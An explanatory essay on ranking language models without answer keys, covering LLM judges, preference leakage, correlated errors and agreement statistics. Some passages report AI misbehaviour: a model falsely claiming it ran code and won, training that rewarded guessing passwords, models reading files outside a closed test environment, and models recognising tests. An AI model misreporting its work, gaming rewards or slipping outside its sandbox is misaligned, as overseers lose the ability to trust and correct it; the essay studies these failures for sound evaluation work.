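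### Ranking models that know more than the judge

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested whether a judge can rank models correctly without an answer key. They used five benchmarks with known answers: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, showed a judge two models' answers, and asked which answer it was more confident was correct. They turned the verdicts into Bradley–Terry scores and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

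With OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b as judge, Spearman's rho was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks, and only 6% to 9% of pairs of models were in the wrong order. SimpleQA was harder because the judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. Even so, its comparisons misordered only 11 of the 55 pairs formed by the 11 models (20%), compared with 21 pairs (38.2%) when it marked each answer right or wrong. Random ordering would misorder about 27.

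Comparing two answers can help because the result doesn't depend on how lenient the judge is. Suppose a judge gives a correct answer a 70% chance of being right and a wrong answer a 60% chance. It might pass both if it marked them separately, but it would pick the correct one if it had to choose between them.

The pattern is less clear in the SimpleQA results for all five judges. The figures for the judges other than gpt-oss-20b are derived from the published values of Kendall's tau.

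| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Pairs misordered by comparisons | Pairs misordered by right-or-wrong marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 (Microsoft) | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gemma-3-27b-it (Google) | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |

Remeli and Hardt conclude that comparisons are more robust than marking when the judge is weak, since comparisons did better for three of the four weak judges. But the margin for gpt-oss-120b is small, and phi-4's comparisons were not much better than chance. Phi-4's marking failed mainly because it marked 77% of non-answers as wrong, which penalised the Claude models for declining to guess. The accuracy ranking ignored non-answers, and the researchers had removed pairs containing one from the comparisons, so the main cause of phi-4's marking failure could not affect them.

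Gemma's marking put the models roughly in order, but almost by accident. It accepted 91% of attempted answers, and the few it rejected came disproportionately from the least accurate models. An evaluator without ground truth could not have known that marking suited Gemma and comparison suited gpt-oss-20b.

On the other four benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b was in the top half of the models tested. Those results are good evidence for pairwise comparison but weak evidence that an older model can judge much stronger ones.

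The ranking also depended partly on something other than correctness. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, yet the judge's choices on those pairs alone reproduced most of the accuracy ranking. One reason is that weaker models often fail to stop after answering and start repeating themselves. To test whether this sways a judge, Remeli and Hardt took 500 such pairs from BBH and added repetition to one answer in each. The judge, o3, originally chose answer A 65% of the time. That fell to 29% when A contained the repetition and rose to 81% when B did. When exactly one answer was correct, repetition made no clear difference, although that test used only 108 pairs.

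Repetition is a useful cue when the candidates range from Qwen3 0.6B, which repeated itself in 98% of its BBH answers, to GPT-4o, which never did. It probably won't help compare two successive releases of a leading model, since both will stop when they have finished answering.

### Close models and pass marks

Successive releases are also often close in ability, which is the case the experiment tested least. Remeli and Hardt dropped models until every remaining pair differed by at least 1 percentage point in accuracy, which removed about 22% of the models on average. When they restored the close models on GSM8K, the number of candidates rose from 27 to 41 and the share of misordered pairs rose from about 7.4% to 9%.

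That small rise doesn't show that the judge can rank models with similar accuracy. Most of the 469 extra pairs match a restored model with one whose accuracy is very different. If 28 of the 820 pairs were close and the judge ordered those at random, the overall error would be about 8.9%, nearly the figure observed. The accuracy ranking isn't reliable for close pairs either, because GSM8K has about 1,300 questions and a gap of less than 1 point can easily be due to chance.

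Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether any of the models is good enough. Three models that answer 90%, 80% and 70% of questions correctly have the same order as three that answer 30%, 20% and 10%. Bradley–Terry scores measure only the gaps between models, so they can't show that every model is bad. Remeli and Hardt found that these scores rise roughly linearly with accuracy, but an evaluator must already know the accuracy of at least two of the models to convert the scores into accuracies.

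Anthropic's audit has a similar limit. The judge scores every transcript on nearly every kind of behaviour, including many that are unlikely to come up in that scenario, so the average score depends heavily on which scenarios Anthropic chose. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. They can suggest that Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse than Opus 5, but not that either is safe enough to release.

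### What an older examiner misses

If a new model is right about something its older judge gets wrong, it will lose the mark every time the point comes up, while its predecessor may share the judge's mistake and keep the mark. For example, Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, the month Anthropic released Mythos 5, so the older model's training data presumably stopped earlier. If Mythos 5.1 correctly describes an event from that month, an older judge may mark the answer as fabricated unless it can look the event up.

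A stronger candidate can also give wrong answers that convince the judge. Anthropic gives an example from an early version of Mythos 5.1, which rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two strategies. It reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it couldn't run code. A careful judge could have caught this by noticing that the conversation included no tool for doing so. If the model had been able to run code, the judge would have needed the full record of what it did, because the final reply would read the same whether or not it had run the strategies. Remeli and Hardt point out that they didn't test models trained to win comparisons, and such training could teach a model to write wrong answers that look right.

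An older model can also set a test that is too easy. Before training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used older models to look for ways to cheat in some of its computer-use tasks. They missed several that the new model later found. For instance, a few tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and training rewarded the model for guessing one. When Anthropic audited the whole set, it flagged about half of the tasks as rewarding cheating or allowing it. Some had been missed because nobody rechecked them after the company improved its procedure.

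A partial remedy may be to give the older model much more computing time and better instructions, which Anthropic has since found help weaker models discover more of these loopholes. The older model may need hours to check what a new model did in minutes, but this could still be cheaper than using a person.

In a question-and-answer exam, the same weakness leads to saturation. If an older model writes 100 questions and two newer models get 97 and 99 right, the gap could easily be due to chance. The older model can avoid this if it doesn't need to know the answers. In SKATE, for example, questions written by weaker models separated two stronger ones.

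In tests of behaviour, a more capable candidate may also notice that the scenario is artificial. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for this. An investigator model used tools that read a candidate's internal activity, and a judge model then rated whether awareness of being tested had shaped the candidate's choices. The judge found that it had in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed what the model did. Without one, an improvement between releases might partly reflect better recognition of tests. *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes one countermeasure, a classifier that flags implausible behaviour by the model playing the auditor.

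### When the new model has learned from its judge

The older model may have written some of the text that the new model learned from, even though it didn't write the new model's answers. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 partly on text generated by other models, which may include older Claude models. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether a judge favours models trained on its own output or on a related model's output.

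GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained one copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on each set of answers, producing three "students" that differed only in their teacher. They did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. The teachers then served as judges, comparing the students' answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, which together contain 1,305 mostly open-ended requests.

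Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that teacher i's student wins when teacher j is the judge. For a pair of teachers i and j, the student's average win rate is

Aᵢ = ½ (W(i, i) + W(i, j))

and the preference leakage score is

½ [ (W(i, i) − Aᵢ) / Aᵢ + (W(j, j) − Aⱼ) / Aⱼ ]

If the students are evenly matched overall, a score of 20% means that each wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. These are the averages over the two benchmarks:

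| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce these scores. But we can't tell from the score which judge is responsible. If GPT-4o split its verdicts evenly and Gemini gave its own student 70% of the wins, the score would be 21%. Since every high score involves Gemini, one judge with unusual preferences could account for much of the effect.

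The scores near zero are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o and Llama may both grade their students fairly, or their grading may be so similar that each rates the other's student as highly as its own. In the second case, both could favour these students over a model trained on human writing, and the score would still be zero.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini.

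| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge, and reused its prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge, and used new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges) | 8.9% |
| Older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges) | 2.8% |

The favourable result for older judges in the last row comes from students trained on the output of models newer than the judge. If a developer trains a new model on the old one's output and then has the old one grade it, the first row applies. If the data came from an intermediate model trained on the judge's output, the middle rows apply, and there the effect barely weakened over the extra generation. The 2.8% may also be low because the older judges were inconsistent. GPT-3.5 was very sensitive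 to the order of the answers in the summary experiment, and such noise moves every win rate towards 50%.

Leakage depends heavily on how the student learns. The leakage score was 23.6% when the student learned to imitate the teacher's answers, but only 5.2% when it learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers that the teacher hadn't written. It was slightly negative when the student only saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt. A developer may therefore create less leakage by using its old model to choose between answers than by using it to write them. When the researchers mixed the teacher's answers with other text, leakage rose with the teacher's share, and they found no share below which it disappeared.

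None of the student models was close to a leading model, and the smallest in each model family tested showed the most leakage. How much leakage would occur in a leading model, trained in several stages on mixed data, is unknown. Li and colleagues also looked for the effect on a real leaderboard. They found that AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than Chatbot Arena did, but three models are too few to support a conclusion.

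Leakage is hard to catch because the judge doesn't seem to recognise answers from a related model. The teachers did about as well as chance at recognising their students' answers. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time, so the answers contained clues to their origin.

Anthropic checks its own judges for favouritism by showing a model transcripts of bad behaviour, labelling the author once as Claude and once as another leading model, and comparing the scores. Mythos 5.1 was 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told that the author was Claude. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear effect, so Mythos 5, the judge in the audit, showed none. But the test detects only a reaction to the name, because a judge that favours the new model's style after helping to form it would give the same score under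 both labels.

Removing the style from students' answers helps only sometimes. When another model rewrote the answers to do this, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, compared with 9.8% when the rewriting targeted layout and 11.2% when it targeted wording. A separate test used comparisons that people had already judged to measure how much more often GPT-4 erred in favour of models trained on its output than against them. The gap was 17.8 points at first, 18.7 after paraphrasing and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. It fell to 7.3 only when the researchers used a separate set of examples to estimate and correct the judge's bias.

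Leakage was smallest on mathematics and larger on writing and programming. An older model from the same family is therefore safer for marking answers that are plainly right or wrong than for choosing the better of two essays.

### A relative or an outsider

Anthropic's internal audit used only Claude models. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company also ran its public tool Petri with models from several developers. According to *Petri*, a summary of the tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played the auditor in 362 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 then scored every transcript, and Anthropic averaged their scores. Averaging reduces the effect of any bias Opus 4.6 has towards Claude models. The choice of judge matters just as much in Bloom, a tool in which models also write the scenarios.

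In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. This kind of test uses another developer's scenarios and judge model and reflects its priorities, but each company has a commercial interest in the result.

Replacing a judge from a candidate's own model family with an unrelated one may not change a ranking. *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing that mixes languages, used two of its twelve candidates, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as judges. A comparison with human ratings suggested some favour towards the GPT family in one of the two writing tasks, but the order of all twelve stayed the same when the researchers ignored the GPT judge's scores for GPT models. Remeli and Hardt also found that correcting for a judge's favour towards its own family only slightly changed their rankings.

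A developer usually wants to know whether the new model behaves better than the last one. If a related judge adds half a point to every model in the family, that comparison is still fair, although both scores are too high. But if the new model has learned more from the judge than the old one did, its score is inflated more, and part of the measured improvement isn't real. So family preference mostly distorts comparisons between developers, while preference leakage can also distort comparisons between one developer's own models.

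A related model may also share the faults it is supposed to find. An outside tester caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside the closed test environment, then searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the judge in Anthropic's audit, so the judge had used this exploit without the company knowing. It is unclear whether the judge would have marked the behaviour down. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal evaluations missed this case and some more serious ones, which outside evaluators caught. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on an earlier system card, thezvi had already expressed worry about the growing automation of those evaluations.

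An outside judge has drawbacks too. The developer doesn't control it, so it may become unavailable. When Li and colleagues tested the effect of style, Gemini 1.5 was no longer available, and they had to use Gemini 2.0 as the judge. An outside judge may also be less independent than it seems, given how closely GPT-4o and Llama agreed about each other's students.

Some grading also requires access that a company is unlikely to give a rival's model. Anthropic let Mythos 5 read many of its internal discussions and asked whether the draft alignment report on Mythos 5.1 was fair. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate but listed several omissions, including two incidents that staff had grouped with the file-reading case. Anthropic replied that it needed other companies' permission to describe them. An older model can evidently criticise its own developer's account, at least when the developer asks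 it to and publishes the model's answer.

If the budget allows, it makes sense to have a related model and an unrelated one grade the same transcripts from the new model and the old one. Suppose the related judge scores the new model 0.8 points higher than the old one, and the unrelated judge scores it only 0.2 points higher. The unrelated judge may have missed some of the improvement, or the related judge may be rewarding habits it passed on to the new model. People can't tell which from the scores alone, so they should read the transcripts on which the two judges differ most.

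## Turning agreement between models into a score

An evaluator who trusts none of the available judges can still count how often the models give the same answer. Under the right conditions, those counts are enough to work out how often each model is right without an answer key. The idea predates language models. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the error rates of observers who contribute to a patient's record when the true facts about the patient are unknown. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, often the majority's. It estimates each observer's error rate from the guess, improves the guess using those error rates, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

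### How three agreement rates reveal three accuracies

Suppose two models answer yes/no questions with accuracies a and b, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. So

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If two models' errors are independent, high agreement is a sign of accuracy. Two models that are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of the questions, while two that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82%. But a single agreement rate isn't enough to work out how accurate each model is, since a perfect model and one that is right 82% of the time also agree on 82%.

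With three models there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, and Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, show that the equations have an exact solution. It is easiest to see after rearranging the formula:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

If g_AB is the agreement between models A and B, and so on, then multiplying two of these equations and dividing by the third leaves only A's accuracy:

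(2a − 1)² = (2g_AB − 1)(2g_AC − 1) / (2g_BC − 1)

Suppose A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their agreement rates are

- A and B: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
- A and C: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66
- B and C: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

An evaluator who sees only these rates can work backwards. For A, (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and a is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

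The square root could also be −0.8, which would make A's accuracy 0.1. Models with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce the same agreement rates as models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because they are wrong together as often as the more accurate models are right together. The evaluator therefore has to assume that most of the models beat chance. This is usually safe for capable models, but it could fail on questions chosen because they have tempting wrong answers.

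The method also needs a lot of questions. If A, B and C answered only 100, B and C would be expected to agree on 62, but about one time in six they would agree on 57 or fewer by chance. If they agreed on 57 and the other two agreement rates stayed the same, the formula would give A an accuracy of 102%.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, extended the approach to any number of models. Instead of raw agreement they use covariance, which allows for each model's general leaning towards yes or no. Two models that say yes to everything agree on every question, but their covariance is zero. If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, the covariance between models i and j is

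(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − d²)

where πᵢ is model i's average accuracy over the two kinds of question, those whose true answer is yes and those whose true answer is no, and d is the difference between the shares of the two kinds. Every covariance then depends on just one number per model, apart from a factor common to all of them, and sorting the models by that number ranks them. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, went on to estimate the accuracies themselves by also looking at how the answers vary in groups of three.

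### When two models share mistakes

All of this depends on the models making errors independently. In the example, B is wrong on 20 questions in 100 and C on 30, so if their mistakes are unrelated, they are both wrong on about 6. Suppose they learned some of the same misconceptions and are both wrong on 16. Their accuracies haven't changed, but they now agree on 82% of the questions, the rate expected of two models that err independently and are each right 90% of the time.

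The table shows the effect on the estimates and the results of a simpler method, in which the evaluator marks each model against the majority answer.

| Model | True accuracy | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, B and C share mistakes | Marked by majority, independent errors | Marked by majority, B and C share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 74% | 89% | 79% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 99% | 85% | 95% |
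| C | 70% | 70% | 83% | 77% | 87% |

Both methods rank the best model last. The evaluator cannot detect this error from the data, because a set of three accuracies fits these three rates perfectly.

With a fourth model, we can check whether the models' errors are independent. For each pair of models, x is 2 × agreement − 1. If all errors are independent, x_AB × x_CD, x_AC × x_BD and x_AD × x_BC must be equal, since each is the product of the same four numbers. If we add a model D that is right 75% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the others', the three products are 0.096, 0.096 and 0.256, so some of the models must share mistakes.

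The check does not show which models share mistakes. The six agreement rates fit the true case, in which B and C share mistakes and the accuracies of A, B, C and D are 90%, 80%, 70% and 75%. They fit equally well if A and D share mistakes and the accuracies are 74%, 99%, 83% and 65%. Platanios and colleagues deal with dependent errors by choosing the solution in which errors are as close to independent as possible. Here this method favours the false case, because A and D are both wrong on only about 6 more questions in 100 than independence would predict, compared with 10 more for B and C in the true case.

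The method's estimates were within a few percentage points of the truth on the two real data sets Platanios and colleagues tried. One data set came from a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as fruit or city. One of the system's classifiers used spelling and another used the surrounding words, so there was good reason to expect their mistakes to differ. There is less reason to expect this of language models trained on much of the same web text.

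Parisi and colleagues also studied what they call a cartel, a group of classifiers whose answers all tend toward the same wrong set. Models that share a misconception would behave the same way without any coordination. A small cartel can be detected because one number per model no longer explains the covariances, and their method can still give good combined answers. But if every model belongs to the cartel, one number per model is again enough. The fit is perfect, and the ranking measures how closely each model matches the shared wrong answers. In the earlier silicon example, a model would rank higher by making the common mistake more consistently.

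### Triplet ranking

Estimating accuracy this way requires answers that either match or don't. *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that also works for longer text. It takes three models at a time and has each one judge the other two, for example by checking whose answers are closer to its own. The hope is that both an expert and a reasonably informed person can spot a novice, so the two better models will both vote against the worst.

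In the version that needs less computation, the model that loses the vote drops out and the next model on the list takes its place. After every model has had a turn, the two remaining models take the top two places in the ranking. The procedure then repeats with the models that dropped out to find the next two. The first-place model decides the order within each later pair, but a coin toss decides the order of the top two because the procedure has no other way to rank them.

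Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that the vote will identify the worst model if

c < a + b − 1 − m

where a, b and c are the accuracies from best to worst, and m is the largest share of questions on which any two models give the same wrong answer. The reason is simple. The two better models must both be right on at least a + b − 1 of the questions, so they match at least that often. The worst model can match either of them on at most c + m, which counts all its correct answers and every mistake it could share.

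With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the two better models give the same answer on at least 70% of the questions. The guarantee holds if 0.6 < 0.7 − m, meaning that every pair of models shares mistakes on fewer than 10% of the questions. If the questions are yes/no and the errors are independent, the two weaker models share the most mistakes, at 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, just under the 10% limit.

Now suppose the worst model also makes every mistake the middle one makes, so that m is 20%. The middle model agrees with the worst on 80% of the questions and with the best on only 74%, so it votes against the best. The worst model does the same, and the best model drops out first. The condition is stricter than it has to be, though. If the best model's mistakes are unrelated to the others', the vote goes wrong only when m exceeds 17%.

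When a question has only a few possible answers, models that get it wrong will often give the same wrong answer. Dhurandhar and colleagues confirmed this with simulated multiple-choice tests, where their methods did very poorly when there were few options. They recommend triplets for long answers, which can be wrong in many different ways.

Their main test of long answers used news summaries by 40 models. They measured success by rank-biased overlap, which compares two rankings, gives more weight to the top places, and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. On 3,000 CNN/DailyMail articles, both triplet methods scored about 0.89 against the true ranking. Comparing each model's summaries with the word pairs most common across all the summaries scored 0.81.

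The "true" ranking came from counting the word pairs each summary shared with a reference summary, and the triplet judges also compared summaries by counting shared word pairs. The result therefore shows that models whose wording resembles other models' wording also tend to match the reference wording, but not that they write better summaries. In a small test, three human annotators chose the best replies from four versions of a chat model. The triplet method agreed with them on the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two.

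### Giving reliable judges more weight

In these votes, a poor model counts as much as a good one. Dhurandhar and colleagues' more thorough version tries to fix this by weighting each model's votes by its current reputation. All models start with a reputation of 1 and judge every possible pair of the others. A model's new reputation is the share of opponents it beats in the weighted vote, and the process repeats until the reputations stop changing. This method assumes that models that answer well also judge well.

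Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the quality of a judge separately from the quality of its answers. They add one number per judge, γ, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−γₖ(a − b))

When A is stronger than B by 1, a judge with a γ of 2 picks A 88% of the time. With a γ of 1, the judge picks A 73% of the time, and with a γ of 0.1, 52% of the time, barely above chance. Fitting the strengths and γ values together reduces the influence of judges whose choices look random.

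In simulations, the new model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true strengths about 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which treats all judges alike, contained them less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. But the simulations used the new model's own formula to generate each verdict independently, so they don't show what happens when real judges make the same mistake about the same answer.

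The framework's developers also point out that γ measures how sharply a judge separates candidates along the fitted ranking, not how often it is correct. If most judges prefer long answers, the fitted ranking will partly reflect length. A judge that ignores length will then seem erratic and lose influence.

The example of A, B and C shows that weighting votes by mistaken accuracy estimates can make a panel less accurate than a simple majority. If errors are independent, the best way to combine yes/no votes is to weight each voter by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its accuracy. The mistaken estimates of 74%, 99% and 83% give weights of about 1.1, 4.6 and 1.6. B outvotes the other two together, so the panel always gives B's answer and is right 80% of the time. A simple majority would have been right 82% of the time, and A alone 90%. The weighting reduced the influence of A, the model that was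 right when the others were wrong. One way to try to avoid rewarding mere conformity is peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other participants' answers.

The choice of voting rule seems to matter less, though a poor one can do worse than a single judge. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six OpenAI and Anthropic models rank anonymous answers from all six, including their own. They merged the rankings by several rules, including Kemeny–Young, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest of the judges' pairwise preferences. On a set of general questions written by GPT-4, they compared the order for each question with Chatbot Arena's overall order, which is based on human votes. Kendall's tau averaged between 0.09 and 0.29 for the individual judges. Seven of the rules scored between 0.32 and 0.37, while instant-runoff voting,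 which eliminates one candidate at a time, scored −0.24. Merging the rankings helped under those seven rules, but no rule came close to the human order on a typical question.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, and compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

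Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes, but the strongest pattern in the first leaderboard was that accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when nothing else connected them. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated link, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would also pick the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the pattern among accurate models, since good models will agree when the key is wrong. Tempting wrong answers make an agreement score less reliable whatever their cause, but a faulty key would make the problem look worse than it is.

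Shared mistakes also change a model's score when another model, the judge, supplies the answer key. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of four-option questions and the candidate on 60%. If their errors are independent, the candidate scores about 51%, because it rarely gets credit for matching one of the judge's mistakes. If the candidate is wrong on every question the judge gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer 60% of the time, it scores 72%. Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation in practice. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated models more accurate than themselves, so the scores of good and bad models ended up closer together than they should be.

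Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. For a question with n options, two independent models with accuracies a and b would agree at a rate of

expected = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (n − 1)

and the similarity score is

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

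The full version of the score uses the probability a model gives each option instead of just its final choice. In the example with shared mistakes, B and C score (0.82 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.53, while A scores 0 with each of them. The score would reveal the shared mistakes, but calculating it requires the models' true accuracies, which an evaluator without an answer key is trying to find out.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

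They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Harder questions explained little of this. All the models are now old, and nobody has shown that the trend continued. If it did, agreement is least trustworthy among the most accurate models, which are the ones people most want to compare.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

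Correlation limits what an evaluator gains by adding judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, borrowed a formula from survey research to put a number on this. If a panel has k judges and the average correlation between their errors is r, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A panel of nine judges is worth nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, but its worth falls to one vote if they always err together. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI. The models judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the panel's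 worth above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6 votes.

Kohli repeated the test on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. SNLI asks the same kind of question. In AlphaNLI the judge picks the more plausible explanation of a situation, and in RewardBench it picks the better of two replies. The last column gives an estimate of how accurate the majority would have been if judges with the same individual error patterns had voted independently.

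| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tasks. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because identifying the best judge requires the correct answers.

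Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong only about 0.02% of the time.

Some of these mistakes are debatable. Kohli deliberately included many items that divided the human annotators, and a judge counts as wrong if it sides with the minority. But ambiguity isn't the main reason the panel is worth so few votes. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes, and on RewardBench, where the answers don't come from a divided vote, it was worth 2.0.

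More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped. Dawid and Skene's method lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their true accuracy, which an evaluator wouldn't normally know, reached 72.2% on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Choosing judges from different developers, as is usually advised, did little here. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different developers. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's worth fell to 1.9 votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard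 items.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found a bigger difference. Its panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, with an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. The correlation within families may be so high because two configurations can differ only in their prompt. Adding a new family helped much more than adding a new prompt. The panel also beat each of its members, so even a panel with so few effective votes can be useful.

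The same formula gives a rough estimate for League of LLMs, where each answer gets seven grades. If those judges' errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges on MNLI, the seven grades would carry about as much information as 2.1 independent ones, and the league's 1,960 grades per subject about as much as 590.

### Agreement that chance would produce anyway

Two judges can also agree often without paying much attention to the answers. If a careful judge passes 90% of them, a judge that passes everything will agree with it 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

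κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two judges would agree if each kept its overall pass rate but gave its verdicts at random. In this case it is also 90%, so kappa is 0. If two judges each pass 90 answers out of 100 and agree on 90, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. This reflects a real weakness, since each judge fails 10 answers but they both fail only 5 of the same ones.

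*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the correction for chance agreement can be. The benchmark tests whether a model can follow several instructions given during a conversation, such as keeping to the persona of a tour guide. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B each checked the replies of 14 models. Any two judges agreed on 94% to 96% of the individual instructions, but kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64, because each judge passed about 90% of the instructions and much of the agreement would therefore be expected by chance.

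The choice of judge changed a model's score by 7 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually the most lenient and GPT-5.5 the strictest. Yet the three judges ranked the models almost identically (rho of at least 0.97), probably because disagreements about single instructions average out over thousands of verdicts.

Circularity could still have entered earlier in the process. Claude Opus 4.6, which came first, wrote the tasks and checklists for this part of the benchmark, and its own replies were used to decide which tasks were solvable enough to keep. The other two judges agreed with the ranking, so favouritism in grading is an unlikely explanation for the result, but all three judges were using tasks that Claude had written.

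Kappa also doesn't measure which models are right. In the example of A, B and C, if half the true answers are yes and no model favors yes or no, kappa is highest for B and C, the pair with the shared mistakes, at 0.64. It is 0.48 for A and B and 0.32 for A and C.

### Less agreement about the best answers

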